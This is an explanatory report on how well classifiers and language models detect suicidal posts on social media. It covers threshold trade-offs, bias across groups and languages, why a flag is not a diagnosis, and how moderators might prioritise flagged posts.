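Commercial moderation services are especially poor at classifying posts that express grief or concern for others. Krishnan and colleagues had a category for posts that mention suicide without any sign that the author is at risk, such as a worried message about a friend. OpenAI's moderation service had an F1 score of at most 0.42 on this category, while the best language model with a psychiatrist's instructions scored 0.79.

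Jokes and sarcasm are hard to tell from sincere posts because the words may be identical. Sawhney, Joshi and colleagues, in *Tweet classification to assist human moderation for suicide prevention*, studied tweets with phrases such as "wanting to die" and built classifiers that also used the author's earlier tweets. Their best model had a sensitivity of 0.81. Earlier tweets can help distinguish someone who usually jokes about exams from someone whose posts have been getting sadder for weeks, but moderators often have no access to the author's timeline and may see only the one tweet.

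Missed posts tend to be ambiguous or veiled. Zuromski and colleagues read all 16 posts missed in their study and found that most were unclear even to a human reader. In one, the writer might have been admitting to suicidal thoughts or only describing what they would do if they ever had them. Dana's post, which never mentions death, could easily be missed too. It might not even count as a miss in the RallyPoint study, since the readers looked for explicit statements.

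*Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025) found that language models could handle explicit suicidal content but struggled with implicit expressions. Explicit warnings in the instructions made them more sensitive. Those models are now old, but part of the difficulty comes from the posts themselves. In tests by Krishnan and colleagues, which included much newer models, every method did worst on posts that expressed passive suicidal thoughts or serious distress without a plan, with a highest F1 score of 0.32. The researchers suggest that text alone often contains too little information to separate passive suicidal thoughts from general distress.

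### What moving the threshold changes

A company can adjust a classifier's threshold to reduce either missed suicidal posts or false alarms, but reducing one increases the other. The table shows invented results for one classifier at three thresholds, based on a million posts, 1,000 of them suicidal. The middle row has the same sensitivity and specificity as the RallyPoint classifier.

| Threshold | Suicidal posts found | Suicidal posts missed | False flags | Precision |
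|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 950 | 50 | 99,900 | 0.9% |
| 0.75 | 850 | 150 | 39,960 | 2% |
| 0.85 | 600 | 400 | 4,995 | 11% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.75 finds 250 more suicidal posts but adds about 140 false flags for each one. Lowering it again to 0.65 finds another 100 and adds about 600 false flags for each. If a moderator spends one minute on each flag, reading all the flags would take about 93 hours at the highest threshold and about 1,680 hours at the lowest.

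The right balance between sensitivity and precision depends on what a flag leads to. Zuromski and colleagues put sensitivity first because they planned to show flagged users a short message encouraging them to use mental health resources. Anyone who didn't need the message could scroll past it. They say higher precision may be preferable where a flag could lead to hospitalisation or a welfare check, because a mistaken flag could invade someone's privacy or harm them.

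A better classifier can miss fewer suicidal posts while keeping the share of false alarms among its flags almost the same. The RallyPoint team's text-only version had a sensitivity of 0.73 and a precision of 0.65. Adding the other information about posts and authors raised sensitivity to 0.85 and left precision almost unchanged at 0.64.

### Differences between groups and languages

A classifier can work well for some people and badly for others without this showing in its overall figures. The clearest evidence concerns depression. Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) recruited 868 US Facebook users for *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*. Half were Black and half were White, with similar ages and genders in each group. They filled in a standard depression questionnaire and shared their status updates.

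White participants with more severe depression used "I", "me" and "my" more often, a pattern that many earlier studies had found, but Black participants showed no such link. The researchers then trained models to predict depression scores from the updates. These are the correlations between predicted and actual scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

| Model trained on posts by | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
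|---|---|---|
| White users | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black users | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The usual remedy for this kind of gap is to collect more training data from the group for which the model does poorly. That may not be enough here, at least with samples of this size, because a model trained only on Black users' posts still did poorly for Black users.

Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or that it may show in ways they did not measure. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, replies that the setting may explain the result, because Facebook is very public and people who face prejudice may save talk of mental illness for more private places. That seems at least as plausible, but the signs would still be missing from the public posts that a platform screens. Neither explanation has much direct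 support yet. A classifier for explicit suicidal statements might not have the same gap.

Dialect can also cause false flags. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews research on hate speech and abuse, including a 2019 study in which models were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. The bias came partly from the people who labelled the training data. Suicide classifiers also learn from human labels and could have a similar problem, but these studies did not test them.

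Work on suicidal content itself has looked more at topics. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026) note that training posts mention depression, anxiety and hopelessness very often but racism and immigration rarely. A classifier may then rely too much on the common topics and respond too weakly to someone whose despair has a less common cause. Examining a model's internal workings, they found that adding artificial posts on neglected topics made the model represent some of those topics more distinctly, including immigration and financial crisis. That analysis did not measure whether the model missed fewer posts by immigrants.

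Results vary widely for languages other than English. In *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on existing collections of posts, four of them about suicidal thoughts. The table gives F1 scores for two of the models, both now several generations old, when told to reason step by step.

| Language | GPT-4o | Ministral 8B, a small open model |
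|---|---|---|
| Thai | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Portuguese | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Arabic | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| Spanish | 0.84 | 0.21 |

Results were worst for Spanish, even though it is one of the world's most widely used languages. The Spanish collection was also the smallest, and each collection had its own posts and labelling rules, so we can't attribute the differences to language alone. The gap between the two models is easier to interpret because both were tested on the same posts. A platform that chooses a small model to save money may lose a lot of accuracy outside English.

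Translating posts first may help, but the evidence is mixed. When Raihan and colleagues translated the posts into English and back again, GPT-4o's score fell by 0.07 in all four languages. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026), translating Levantine Arabic call transcripts into English did not reduce performance. That study translated the text only once, which left fewer chances for errors, and it used one sample and one translation model.

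There is much less evidence on age and gender. Only eight of the 18 studies that García-Martínez and colleagues reviewed directly reported basic demographic details. Where studies gave participants' gender, most participants were women, although men die by suicide considerably more often. In the RallyPoint study, by contrast, 86% of users were men. The study had too few suicidal posts to compare groups. If women wrote one in seven of the 110 suicidal posts in the test, or about 16, one more missed post would lower the measured sensitivity for women by about six percentage points.

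A classifier with the same sensitivity and specificity for everyone would still have lower precision for groups in which suicidal posts are rarer. If one in 100 posts by teenagers and one in 1,000 posts by adults were suicidal, precision based on the RallyPoint figures would be 18% for teenagers and 2% for adults.

Researchers can test whether an author's stated identity affects the result. *HALF* (2025) describes a method that removes clues to identity from a post and creates 18 versions with different combinations of gender, ethnicity and age. If Dana's post passed the threshold when it described its author as a young woman but not as an old man, the classifier would be treating the same words differently. This test would not detect the problem that Rai and colleagues found, because it changes only the author's stated identity, not the rest of the writing.

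## Why is a flag not a diagnosis?

A flag is not a diagnosis because it describes a piece of text rather than a person. If the classifier worked as intended, the flag on Dana's post means that her twelve words and her friends' comments resemble posts that earlier readers called suicidal. A moderator would need evidence beyond the score to conclude that she wrote about suicide, that she is thinking about it tonight, that she is depressed or that she is about to make an attempt.

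### What someone can conclude from a flag

| Possible conclusion | Evidence that would support it | What the moderator has |
|---|---|---|
| The post resembles posts labelled suicidal | The score, and a test of the classifier | The flag, and perhaps the score |
| The post expresses suicidal thoughts | A careful reading in context | The post and some comments |
| Dana has suicidal thoughts now | Her answers to direct questions | No answers |
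| Dana has a mental disorder | A clinical examination and her history | Neither |
| Dana will attempt suicide | Records of what happened to many similar people | No such records |

A careful reader can tell roughly what a post expresses, although trained readers often disagree. It is harder to know what Dana is thinking, and someone would have to ask her to find out. She may have just resigned from the committee that runs the school fair, and "all of it" may mean the committee's work. Or she may have felt suicidal when she wrote the post and better an hour later, after her friend rang.

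A diagnosis requires more than her answer to that question. A clinician would also want to know how long she had felt this way, how she was sleeping and working, and whether a physical illness, a drug or a bereavement better explained how she felt. Suicidal thoughts can be a symptom of depression, but some people have them without being depressed, and many depressed people never have them.

Suicide risk is the chance of an event, not a condition a person has, so it is not a diagnosis either. A clinician may diagnose depression in someone who is in no immediate danger, or find no disorder in a man who is in immediate danger after losing his business.

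A hypothetical example shows why a flag doesn't reliably predict a suicide attempt. Suppose 1,000 people each have one post flagged, 200 of those posts express suicidal thoughts, and 160 of the people who wrote those 200 still have such thoughts when a moderator reads the post. Among US adults between 2015 and 2019, roughly one person attempted suicide for every seven or eight who had suicidal thoughts in a given year. At that rate, about 20 of the 160 would attempt suicide within a year, and perhaps two within a month. People who post about suicide may be at greater risk than others who think about it, so the real number could be several times higher. Even then, a moderator who expected all 1,000 people to attempt suicide within a month would be wrong about nearly all of them.

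Researchers do not always agree on what they are measuring. Krishnan and colleagues point out that "suicide content detection" can mean grading either how much harm a post might do to its readers or how worried to be about its author. A post that encourages others to harm themselves may come from someone in no danger, while Dana's post is harmless to read. Some older datasets instead give one label to a user's whole posting history. A classifier that does well on one of these tasks may do badly on another.

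### Do online labels match clinical diagnoses?

Clinical records are hard to obtain, so most classifiers in this field learn from things people do online, such as joining a forum or announcing a diagnosis. *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such behavior can stand in for clinical records in the case of schizophrenia.

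The researchers trained three classifiers, each on a different group of Twitter users whom a study might treat as having the illness: 861 followers of a support organisation's account, 412 people who had written that they had a diagnosis, and 153 people whose announcements psychiatrists had judged genuine. They trained a fourth on the Facebook and Twitter archives of 68 patients whom clinicians had diagnosed. Each classifier also had a comparison group.

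The team tested each classifier within its own dataset, then tried all four on the same 20 patients and nine healthy volunteers. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen person with the condition, or the label, above a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| The classifier learned from | AUC within its own dataset | AUC on patients and healthy volunteers |
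|---|---|---|
| Followers of a support account | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| People who announced a diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Announcements that psychiatrists judged genuine | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Diagnosed patients | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The classifier that performed best on its own dataset performed worst on patients. It identified two of the 20 patients and wrongly flagged five of the nine healthy volunteers. It had learned the vocabulary of people who take an interest in mental health, giving high weights to "illness", "stigma" and "mental health". The patients rarely used those words, and one wrote mostly about travel and hobbies. Using psychiatrists' judgement improved the result only to the level of guessing. The psychiatrists had read 21 posts per person and did not know anyone's medical history.

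The final test had only 29 people, so a few different patients could have moved these figures a lot. The three stand-in classifiers were also at a disadvantage because they had learned from public Twitter accounts, whereas 99% of the posts by patients and volunteers came from Facebook, and the patients mostly kept their accounts private. The fourth classifier had learned from people recruited in the same way as those in the test. Schizophrenia also differs from suicidal thoughts, which people may state outright. The study still shows that a classifier can match online labels very well but fail on patients, and that nobody would notice the failure without testing it on patients.

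Few researchers have run that kind of test. *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (2025), which looks back on this work, attributes this to researchers relying too much on online behaviour and being too eager to build models at scale. In *Mental Health Risk Detection From Social Media Text Data*, He, He and Liu (2026) reviewed 136 journal articles published since 2021, 38 of them about suicide or self-harm. In 104 of the 136, the labels came from platform features such as forums, hashtags and keywords. Seven used questionnaires and six used clinical or service records. The review left out conference papers, where much computer science first appears, so the share across the whole field may differ.

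Language can carry clinical information when researchers have clinical labels to train on. *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts* linked the Facebook posts of 999 consenting patients to their medical records. Adding language to demographic information improved predictions for 18 of 21 groups of conditions, and it worked particularly well for diabetes, anxiety, depression and psychoses. But those patients had written an average of about 20,000 words each, compared with Dana's twelve. Predicting a condition better than demographics alone is also a much lower standard than diagnosing it.

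### How well can clinicians predict suicide?

Better labels might help a platform recognise depression, but they would not make suicide attempts easy to predict. Clinicians find it hard to predict them even when they assess someone in person.

*Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians’ Assessments of Suicide Risk* (Nonacs, 2025) describes the results of a study by Bentley, Kennedy and colleagues of 89,957 patients at 12 American hospitals. Clinicians asked patients about suicidal thoughts, plans, behaviour and intent, then rated their risk as minimal, low, moderate or high. The researchers checked which patients visited an emergency department for a suicide attempt within 90 days. They also built models from 87 items the clinicians had recorded.

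| Where the assessment took place | Recorded attempt within 90 days | AUC of clinicians' ratings | AUC of the best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient clinic | 0.12% | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Hospital ward | 0.79% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Emergency department | 2.40% | 0.60 | 0.76 |

In emergency departments, clinicians' ratings were only slightly better than guessing at predicting suicide attempts. Treatment may partly explain this, because patients rated as high risk are more likely to get help that prevents an attempt. The models did better, but they depended on information that a clinician had gathered by talking to the patient. Even in emergency departments, more than 97 in 100 patients had no recorded attempt in the next three months.

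Other prediction models have the same difficulty. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* reviewed 53 studies in which the outcome was suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. Sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82% and specificity from 91% to 95%. At the rates of suicide and self-harm in the studies' samples, between 6% and 17% of the people an algorithm flagged would go on to die by suicide or be treated in hospital for self-harm.

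The review also estimated results for other populations, using a likelihood ratio of 10. This means that an algorithm picks out people who will have the outcome ten times as often as people who will not. The ratio links the odds before and after the test:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

If two in 100 people will have the outcome, someone the algorithm flags has about a 17% chance of having it (odds of 20 to 98). If only one in 10,000 will, the chance is about 0.1%. These match the review's figures for medium-prevalence and low-prevalence populations. A platform that screens all its users is closer to the low-prevalence case.

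*Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents* pooled 24 models for suicide attempts and found an AUC of 0.84. Such models rank young people by risk fairly well, but if attempts are rare, most of those ranked near the top will still not attempt suicide.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes guidance for the health service in England. Its *Self-harm* (2022) advises clinicians not to use risk scales, or low, medium and high risk categories, to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment and who can go home. Clinicians should instead find out what the person needs and how to keep them safe, by talking in private about their past, present circumstances, coming events and sources of support. Mental health professionals should also produce a risk formulation, which explains why this particular person is at risk and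 what might help.

Some research supports NICE's advice. The University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used* summarises a 2017 study of scales used after self-harm. Most of the scales predicted no better than clinicians' or patients' own ratings, and some did considerably worse.

A low rating can also mislead if it is taken to mean that a person is safe. The University of Nottingham cites a national inquiry into suicides between 2009 and 2019. Among people who had been in contact with mental health services in the week before they died, services had rated 80% as low risk. The ratings may still have had some value, because clinicians may rate most patients as low risk. If they gave that rating to 95% of patients, for example, the other 5% would account for 20% of the deaths and would die at nearly five times the rate of the rest.

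*Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention* (Seyedsalehi and Fazel, 2026) argues that NICE's advice against prediction tools went further than its evidence allowed. NICE's review included only two studies, both comparing how well different professionals predicted repeated self-harm, and left out a large body of research on how accurately models predict. The committee relied mainly on its own experience and feared that clinicians would use tools to deny care, but nobody has shown that this happens more with tools than without them. Seyedsalehi and Fazel also object that NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* extended the advice to all mental health practitioners without a new review. NHS England's reason for the advice is that suicidal thoughts can change too quickly for prediction to be reliable.

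Fazel helped develop some of these tools, as the article declares. The criticism of NICE's evidence still seems fair, but it offers little support for predicting suicide from flags. One of those tools, OxSATS, estimates the chance that someone will die by suicide within 12 months of going to specialist services after self-harm. According to *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model for suicide*, OxSATS was developed using data on 53,172 people in Sweden and needs 11 facts about the patient. In the English test, clinicians had recorded most of this information during assessments. Unlike the flag on Dana's post, OxSATS applies to a defined group of people and predicts a defined outcome over a fixed period. Even so, Seyedsalehi and Fazel oppose using such tools in clinics until researchers have tested how they affect decisions and patients.

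### How people come to read a flag as a diagnosis

The names of the labels can lead people to treat a flag as a diagnosis, even if nobody at the platform claims it is one. Krishnan and colleagues sort posts into four levels based on the C-SSRS: Indicator, Ideation, Behavior and Attempt. A post counts as Behavior if its author is considering a method, although the C-SSRS treats that as ideation and reserves behaviour for acts and preparations. Attempt includes goodbyes and immediate plans, but a moderator who saw "Attempt: 0.83" beside a post might reasonably think that its author had already tried to end their life.

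Such labels can also be mistaken for forecasts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Protective Factor-Aware Dynamic Influence Learning for Suicide Risk Prediction on Social Media*, describe their system as predicting people's "future suicidality". The system predicts the risk level that readers assigned to a user's next post on r/SuicideWatch. Posts were about two and a half days apart on average. The data cover 237 users who had each posted at least seven times within a week. If a user stopped posting, whether because they had recovered, lost interest or died, there was no next post to predict. The system may be useful for anticipating what people will write, but the study did not check whether anyone attempted suicide.

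Even a well-calibrated score of 0.83 gives only the chance that readers would call the post suicidal, but it is easy to misread as an 83% chance of a suicide attempt. Health professionals make comparable mistakes. *Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* (2023) puts the positive predictive value of risk tools below 5%, "which means they are wrong over 95% of the time". The tools are actually wrong about more than 95% of the people they flag. They could still be right about most people overall, because they may correctly leave most people unflagged.

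A flagged post can also lead people to call its author a "suicidal user". Meta writes that its technology identifies "possible suicide or self-injury content" and, in the next sentence, that it identifies "possible distress", which is a property of a person rather than a post. Krishnan and colleagues prompted their language models for "the suicide risk level of a social media post", though only a person can be at risk of suicide.

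Keeping the flag makes this worse. If Facebook stored it on Dana's account, a moderator might see "one previous suicide flag" eight months later and read a complaint about her job differently. Li and colleagues note that the period when someone is most likely to act often lasts only minutes or hours, so an old flag is weak evidence about her present state. NICE tells clinicians to treat each episode of self-harm in its own right, because a person's reasons may change. Psychiatric Times' *Requiring AI-Driven Suicide Risk Stratification in Emergency Settings* (2026) presents both sides of a debate on whether hospitals should have to use AI to rate suicide risk. One objection raises a similar worry about hospital records, that a mistaken entry could mark a patient as high risk for life.

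Caveats also tend to disappear when one person passes a flag to another. In Dana's case, the moderator might write "possible passive ideation, no plan, may be about something else". The emergency call handler, who needs something short, might type "suicidal female, report from Facebook". The officers who knock on her door would then know less than the moderator did about how uncertain the flag was, although they have more power to act on it.

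### What Meta's disclaimer changes

Meta describes its algorithms as tools for finding content, "not intended to diagnose or treat" any condition, in a note it added to its older articles in 2021. The note appears on both Card's article and *Partnering with Experts to Protect People from Self-Harm and Suicide* (Davis, 2019), and refers readers to Meta's Safety Center. Meta's current page on suicide prevention does not repeat the disclaimer.

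The disclaimer is reasonable, but it covers only what the company intends, and the people who act on a flag may never see it. A sentence at the top of an old article cannot change the threshold for a flag or give a moderator any new information about Dana. To affect a decision, the disclaimer would have to appear beside the flag, and the moderator would have to pass it on when calling the emergency services.

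The disclaimer also covers only diagnosis and treatment. Meta still asks moderators to judge whether someone is at imminent risk of harm, a prediction that clinicians find difficult even after an interview. A company can truthfully deny diagnosing anyone and still send police to someone who was never in danger. The disclaimer may matter more in law, where a maker's stated purpose can help determine whether software counts as a medical device.

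### The case for clinical grading

Krishnan and colleagues argue that platforms' classifiers need more clinical detail. They write that nearly everyone in a crisis forum is at some risk, so a clinician would ask what level of response each person needs. Someone with passive suicidal thoughts may need a conversation and a safety plan, while someone with a suicide plan and the means to carry it out may need an evaluation that day.

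A platform that cannot tell these two people apart has to treat them alike. If it treats both as emergencies, it overloads crisis services and subjects people to interventions they don't need, which may discourage them from seeking help again. If it gives both a gentle response, it may fail the person in immediate danger. A yes-or-no flag also exhausts moderators with alarms. The researchers add that California now requires operators of companion chatbots to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation.

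The test used 516 posts collected from r/SuicideWatch during one week in May 2026. Jungjin Kim, a psychiatrist and co-author, assigned each post to a level, and each level corresponds to a response.

| Level | What the post contains | Posts | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | A mention of suicide with no sign that the author is at risk | 127 | Make sure resources are available |
| Ideation | Passive suicidal thoughts or serious distress | 54 | Direct contact, safety planning and follow-up |
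| Behavior | Active thoughts with a method, access to means or urgency | 123 | Prompt evaluation |
| Attempt | A past or imminent attempt, a goodbye or an immediate plan | 212 | Emergency care |

OpenAI's moderation service was good at separating the two lower levels from the two higher ones, with an F1 score of 0.860, but its average F1 score across the levels was 0.395 when it had to distinguish all four. Its main error was rating posts too high. It put 69 of the 123 Behavior posts and 21 of the 54 Ideation posts in the Attempt level, so a platform that acted on its ratings would have treated those 90 posts as emergencies.

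The researchers then gave language models a prompt that Kim had written, with a clinical definition of each level. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, had an average F1 score of 0.562, and 89% of its grades were within one level of Kim's. Using it cost about a dollar per thousand posts. Larger and newer models did no better, so Krishnan and colleagues credit the clinical prompt for most of the improvement.

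The score of 0.860 is only 0.07 above what a program would have scored by putting every post in the two higher levels, which held 335 of the 516 posts. With the clinical prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.836, slightly below the moderation service, on the distinction that would matter most for deciding who needs urgent attention.

A more serious problem is that Kim wrote the definitions, the prompt and all 516 labels. He finished the definitions and the prompt before he labelled any posts, so he could not adjust the prompt to fit the labels. But a model that follows his instructions will tend to agree with his labels. The moderation service had no such instructions, and the researchers converted its scores into four levels using cut-offs they chose by hand. They also did not test the language models with a prompt that left the levels undefined, so they cannot tell how much of the gain came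 from the clinical definitions and how much from using a language model at all.

Two other psychiatrists graded 20 of the posts. Their grades never differed from Kim's by more than one level, which is encouraging, but both worked in his department, and a random 20 posts would include only about two from the Ideation level, where every classifier did worst. The language models also did much better than the moderation service on a second set of 405 short statements, but a clinician had written those statements to fit a set of categories. Two of the three authors list a company, Wondi AI, among their affiliations, which adds to the case for an independent repeat, though it does not make the figures wrong. Krishnan and colleagues say the most valuable next step would be for a second clinical team to write its own definitions and label the posts.

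Kim worked from single posts, without interviews, medical histories or any knowledge of what happened to the people who wrote them. The researchers acknowledge these limits and write that what the benchmark measures "is not suicide risk." Yet elsewhere in the paper they describe their scale as grading "the risk of the author", so even researchers who know the difference can word it imprecisely.

### Grading urgency without diagnosing

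A platform can respond differently to different posts without diagnosing anyone. Krishnan and colleagues describe their label as a stand-in for how strong a response the post warrants. Used that way, the label helps the platform decide how soon someone should find out more. Similarly, an emergency call handler who sends an ambulance to a man with chest pain is deciding that someone should examine him quickly, not diagnosing a heart attack. That decision can be right even if he turns out to have indigestion.

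The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses predictions in a similar way. According to Psychiatric Times, its REACH-VET programme uses machine learning to find the 0.1% of veterans at highest risk, whose suicide rate is 30 times the department's general rate. Staff then offer them safety planning and closer follow-up. After adjusting for differences between the groups, researchers found a 5% fall in documented suicide attempts. Staff can ring a veteran to ask how things are going without believing that the veteran will attempt suicide or has a particular illness. However, they have medical records and an existing relationship with the patient, which a social platform lacks.

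A grade of urgency should last only until someone has more information. If Dana's post gets a high grade and she tells the moderator it was about the school fair, the grade has served its purpose and the company can discard it. A diagnosis needs much stronger evidence because it is supposed to remain useful for longer, guiding treatment and informing other clinicians. The few words in Dana's post may be enough reason to contact her tonight, but not to record that she has depression.

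Naming the levels after what the moderator should do, such as "Read within ten minutes", could make this clearer. A moderator may take a name like "Ideation" to mean that someone has already established what Dana is thinking.

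## In what order should moderators read flagged posts?

A label such as "Read within ten minutes" helps only if a moderator is free in that time. Suppose a platform flags 4,000 posts a day and its moderators have time to read 3,000. Every flag means the same thing, so from the flags alone, moderators have no reason to read one post before another. The platform can keep all the flags and choose which posts to read first, rather than raise the threshold and miss more posts like Dana's.

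### Arrival, severity band or score

The simplest queue is sorted by when posts arrive. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 volunteer moderators on Reddit, where reported and filtered posts of all kinds collect in one queue. Of the 106 who used it, 56 went through it in order for at least part of their routine. Some read the newest posts first, to deal with ongoing conversations. Others started with the oldest, which one moderator called "the fairer option".

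Reading the oldest first works well as long as moderators keep up. On the invented platform the backlog grows by 1,000 posts a day, so after a week a new post waits more than two days, however urgent it is. If moderators read the newest first, they see tonight's posts quickly, but they leave about 1,000 posts a day that probably nobody ever reads.

Moderators who use severity bands finish the most serious band before starting the next. The Australian youth service ReachOut uses four. Bands are easy to explain, but Resnik (2022), in *Moving from Individual Predictions to Population Priorities in Suicide Prevention*, pointed out that labels alone give no order within a risk level. If 300 posts land in the top band at once, moderators need another rule to order them. A crowded top band is more likely when a classifier rates posts too high, as OpenAI's moderation service did in Krishnan and colleagues'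 test.

A ranked queue orders posts by score, so moderators always know which one to read next. It works even if the scores are poor estimates of probability, because only their order matters. But a post scored 0.83 comes before one scored 0.82 even when the difference is noise.

Moderators also mix these rules. One Reddit moderator advised clearing the obvious cases first, then working from oldest to newest while moving severe cases ahead. Facebook has used software to order its queue since 2017. Rosen said that year that the reports it accelerated reached local authorities twice as quickly as others. Some of that difference may come from the posts themselves, since a moderator can decide faster when the danger is obvious.

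### Time-biased gain

Comparing queues requires a criterion for a good order. In *A Prioritization Model for Suicidality Risk Assessment*, Shing, Resnik and Oard (2020) proposed counting how many people at high risk someone reading the posts can expect to find before running out of time. They used time-biased gain, a measure Mark Smucker and Charles Clarke developed for search engines.

The list ranks people, each with a collection of posts. The reader, a clinician or another trained person, looks at a short summary of the first person and decides whether to open the full record. After reading the record, the reader decides whether the person is at high risk, then moves on to the next. The measure adds up a value for every position *k* in the list:

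time-biased gain = Σ *g*(*k*) × *D*(*T*(*k*))

The gain, *g*(*k*), is the chance that the reader opens the record at position *k* and correctly judges that person to be at high risk. It is zero for anyone who is not at high risk. *T*(*k*) is the time the reader can expect to spend on everybody higher in the list. The discount, *D*, shrinks the gain as that time grows:

*D*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Here *h* is the half-life, the time by which half of all readers would have stopped reading. If a reader takes *h* seconds to reach a person, that person counts half as much as they would at the top of the list. If it takes 2*h* seconds, they count a quarter as much.

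The expected time spent on one person, whose record contains *W* words, is:

time = summary time + chance of opening × (0.018 × *W* + 7.8 seconds)

| Parameter | Person at high risk | Person not at high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Time to read the summary | 4.4 seconds | 4.4 seconds |
| Chance of opening the record | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Chance of then judging the person to be at high risk | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| Reading time per word | 0.018 seconds | 0.018 seconds |
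| Fixed time to judge a record | 7.8 seconds | 7.8 seconds |

The gain for a person at high risk is therefore 0.64 × 0.77, or about 0.49. Even at the top of the list, such a person counts for only about half, because the reader may skip the record or misjudge it. The 0.27 in the last column isn't part of the sum, so wrongly judging someone to be at high risk takes up the reader's time but doesn't lower the total.

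Smucker and Clarke estimated these values from people searching for documents in a search-engine test, the TREC 2005 Robust track, not from moderators. The test used a collection of English news, according to Hugging Face's *aquaint_trec-robust-2005*, so 0.64 is the chance that someone looking for news opened a relevant article after seeing its summary. *Time-Biased Gain* (Clarke, 2013) presents calibration against real users as a main strength of the measure, but the measure loses much of that strength when the users were doing a different job. Shing and colleagues planned their own user studies to replace the values.

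### A worked example

Suppose each person has written 500 words and *h* is 30 minutes, or 1,800 seconds. A full record takes 0.018 × 500 + 7.8 = 16.8 seconds. The expected time for a person not at high risk is 4.4 + 0.39 × 16.8, or about 11 seconds, so 100 such people take about 1,095 seconds. The discount after that time is 2^(−1,095/1,800), or about 0.66.

A person at high risk therefore contributes about 0.49 at the top of the list and about 0.32 after 100 people who are not.

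The result depends heavily on reading speed. At 0.018 seconds a word, the reader covers more than 3,000 words a minute, which may suit skimming news for a topic but not judging whether someone is in danger. At 240 words a minute, reading the same 100 people's posts would take about 94 minutes, and the next person would contribute only about 0.06, so the borrowed speed greatly understates the harm of a badly ordered queue.

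The measure can also be used to compare the three queues. Suppose 1,000 people await review, 50 of them are at high risk, and moderators read at the original speed. In the banded queue, the upper band holds 200 people, including 35 of the 50 at high risk. The ranked queue also orders people within that band, and puts 25 of those 35 among the first 60.

| Queue | Time-biased gain |
|---|---|
| By arrival | About 6 |
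| Two severity bands | About 12 |
| Ranked score | About 14 |
| Perfect order | About 21 |

With these invented numbers, roughly sorting posts into two bands gives most of the improvement over reading them in the order they arrive. Ranking posts within a band helps only as far as the scores can distinguish between the people who wrote them.

### Why each person's posts need an order too

Shing and colleagues used the full Reddit histories of people who had posted on r/SuicideWatch. Experts judged one of these people to be at severe risk and picked out only two of that person's 1,326 posts as evidence. If the posts averaged 50 words, reading them all would take about 20 minutes at the skimming speed and more than four and a half hours at 240 words a minute. Putting this person at the front of the queue would do little good if the moderator had to read all the other posts before reaching those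 two.

The researchers therefore extended the measure to cover both orders and called it hierarchical time-biased gain. It assumes that a reader goes through a person's posts in the order shown and stops on reaching one that settles the matter. If post *l* has *W*(*l*) words and a chance *R*(*l*) of making the reader stop, the expected time to read a record is:

time = 0.018 × Σ *W*(*l*) × (1 − *R*(1)) × … × (1 − *R*(*l* − 1)) + 7.8 seconds

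The product is the chance that no earlier post has made the reader stop. *R* came from the experts' choices. It was 1 if one expert picked a post as the best evidence of severe risk, 0.5 for moderate risk and 0.25 for low risk.

Suppose a person has a 40-word post with an *R* of 0.5 and a 400-word post with an *R* of 1. The reader reads an average of 40 + 0.5 × 400 = 240 words if the short post comes first, and always reads 400 if the long one does. Shing and colleagues proved that sorting posts by *R* divided by *W*, highest first, minimizes the expected reading time.

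Facebook's 2017 tools applied a similar idea to video. Reviewers could see where comments, reactions and reports increased, and go straight to those points.

### How the joint ranking model did

Shing and colleagues built a neural network that learns which words matter in a sentence, which sentences matter in a post and which posts matter for judging a person's risk. They trained it on one risk label per person, and the weights it assigns to posts can also be used to order them for reading. They tested it on 242 people whose posts four experts had assessed. The experts judged 42 to be at severe risk, and the researchers counted everyone else, including people at moderate risk, as not at risk.

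The table shows hierarchical time-biased gain with a half-life of three hours, which corresponds to an average reading time of about four hours and 20 minutes. The simpler network weights every post equally when it scores a person. Logistic regression is a standard statistical method that adds up weighted features of the text.

| Method for ranking people | Oldest posts first | Newest posts first | Posts by the network's weights |
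|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 10.05 | 11.70 | 12.05 |
| Simpler network | 10.15 | 12.09 | 12.35 |
| Full network | 9.98 | 12.17 | 12.49 |

The joint model, which uses the full network for both orders, scored 12.49, compared with 11.70 for the researchers' main baseline, logistic regression with the newest posts first. That difference is slightly less than one more person found among the 242. A perfect order would have scored 20.39. The joint model's lead over the simpler network using the same post order was not statistically significant.

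Changing the order of posts moved the score by about two points or more, while changing the method for ranking people always moved it by less than 0.5. Showing the newest posts first gave most of the improvement from reordering posts, and it needs no model.

The measure also capped reading at 50 posts per person. If none of the first 50 contained relevant evidence, the person counted as missed. Doubling the half-life to six hours raised the joint model's score only to 13.12, so the 50-post limit probably explains much of the remaining gap. All of these results come from simulated readers, and 17% of the people in the test were at severe risk, a far higher share than a platform would find among its users.

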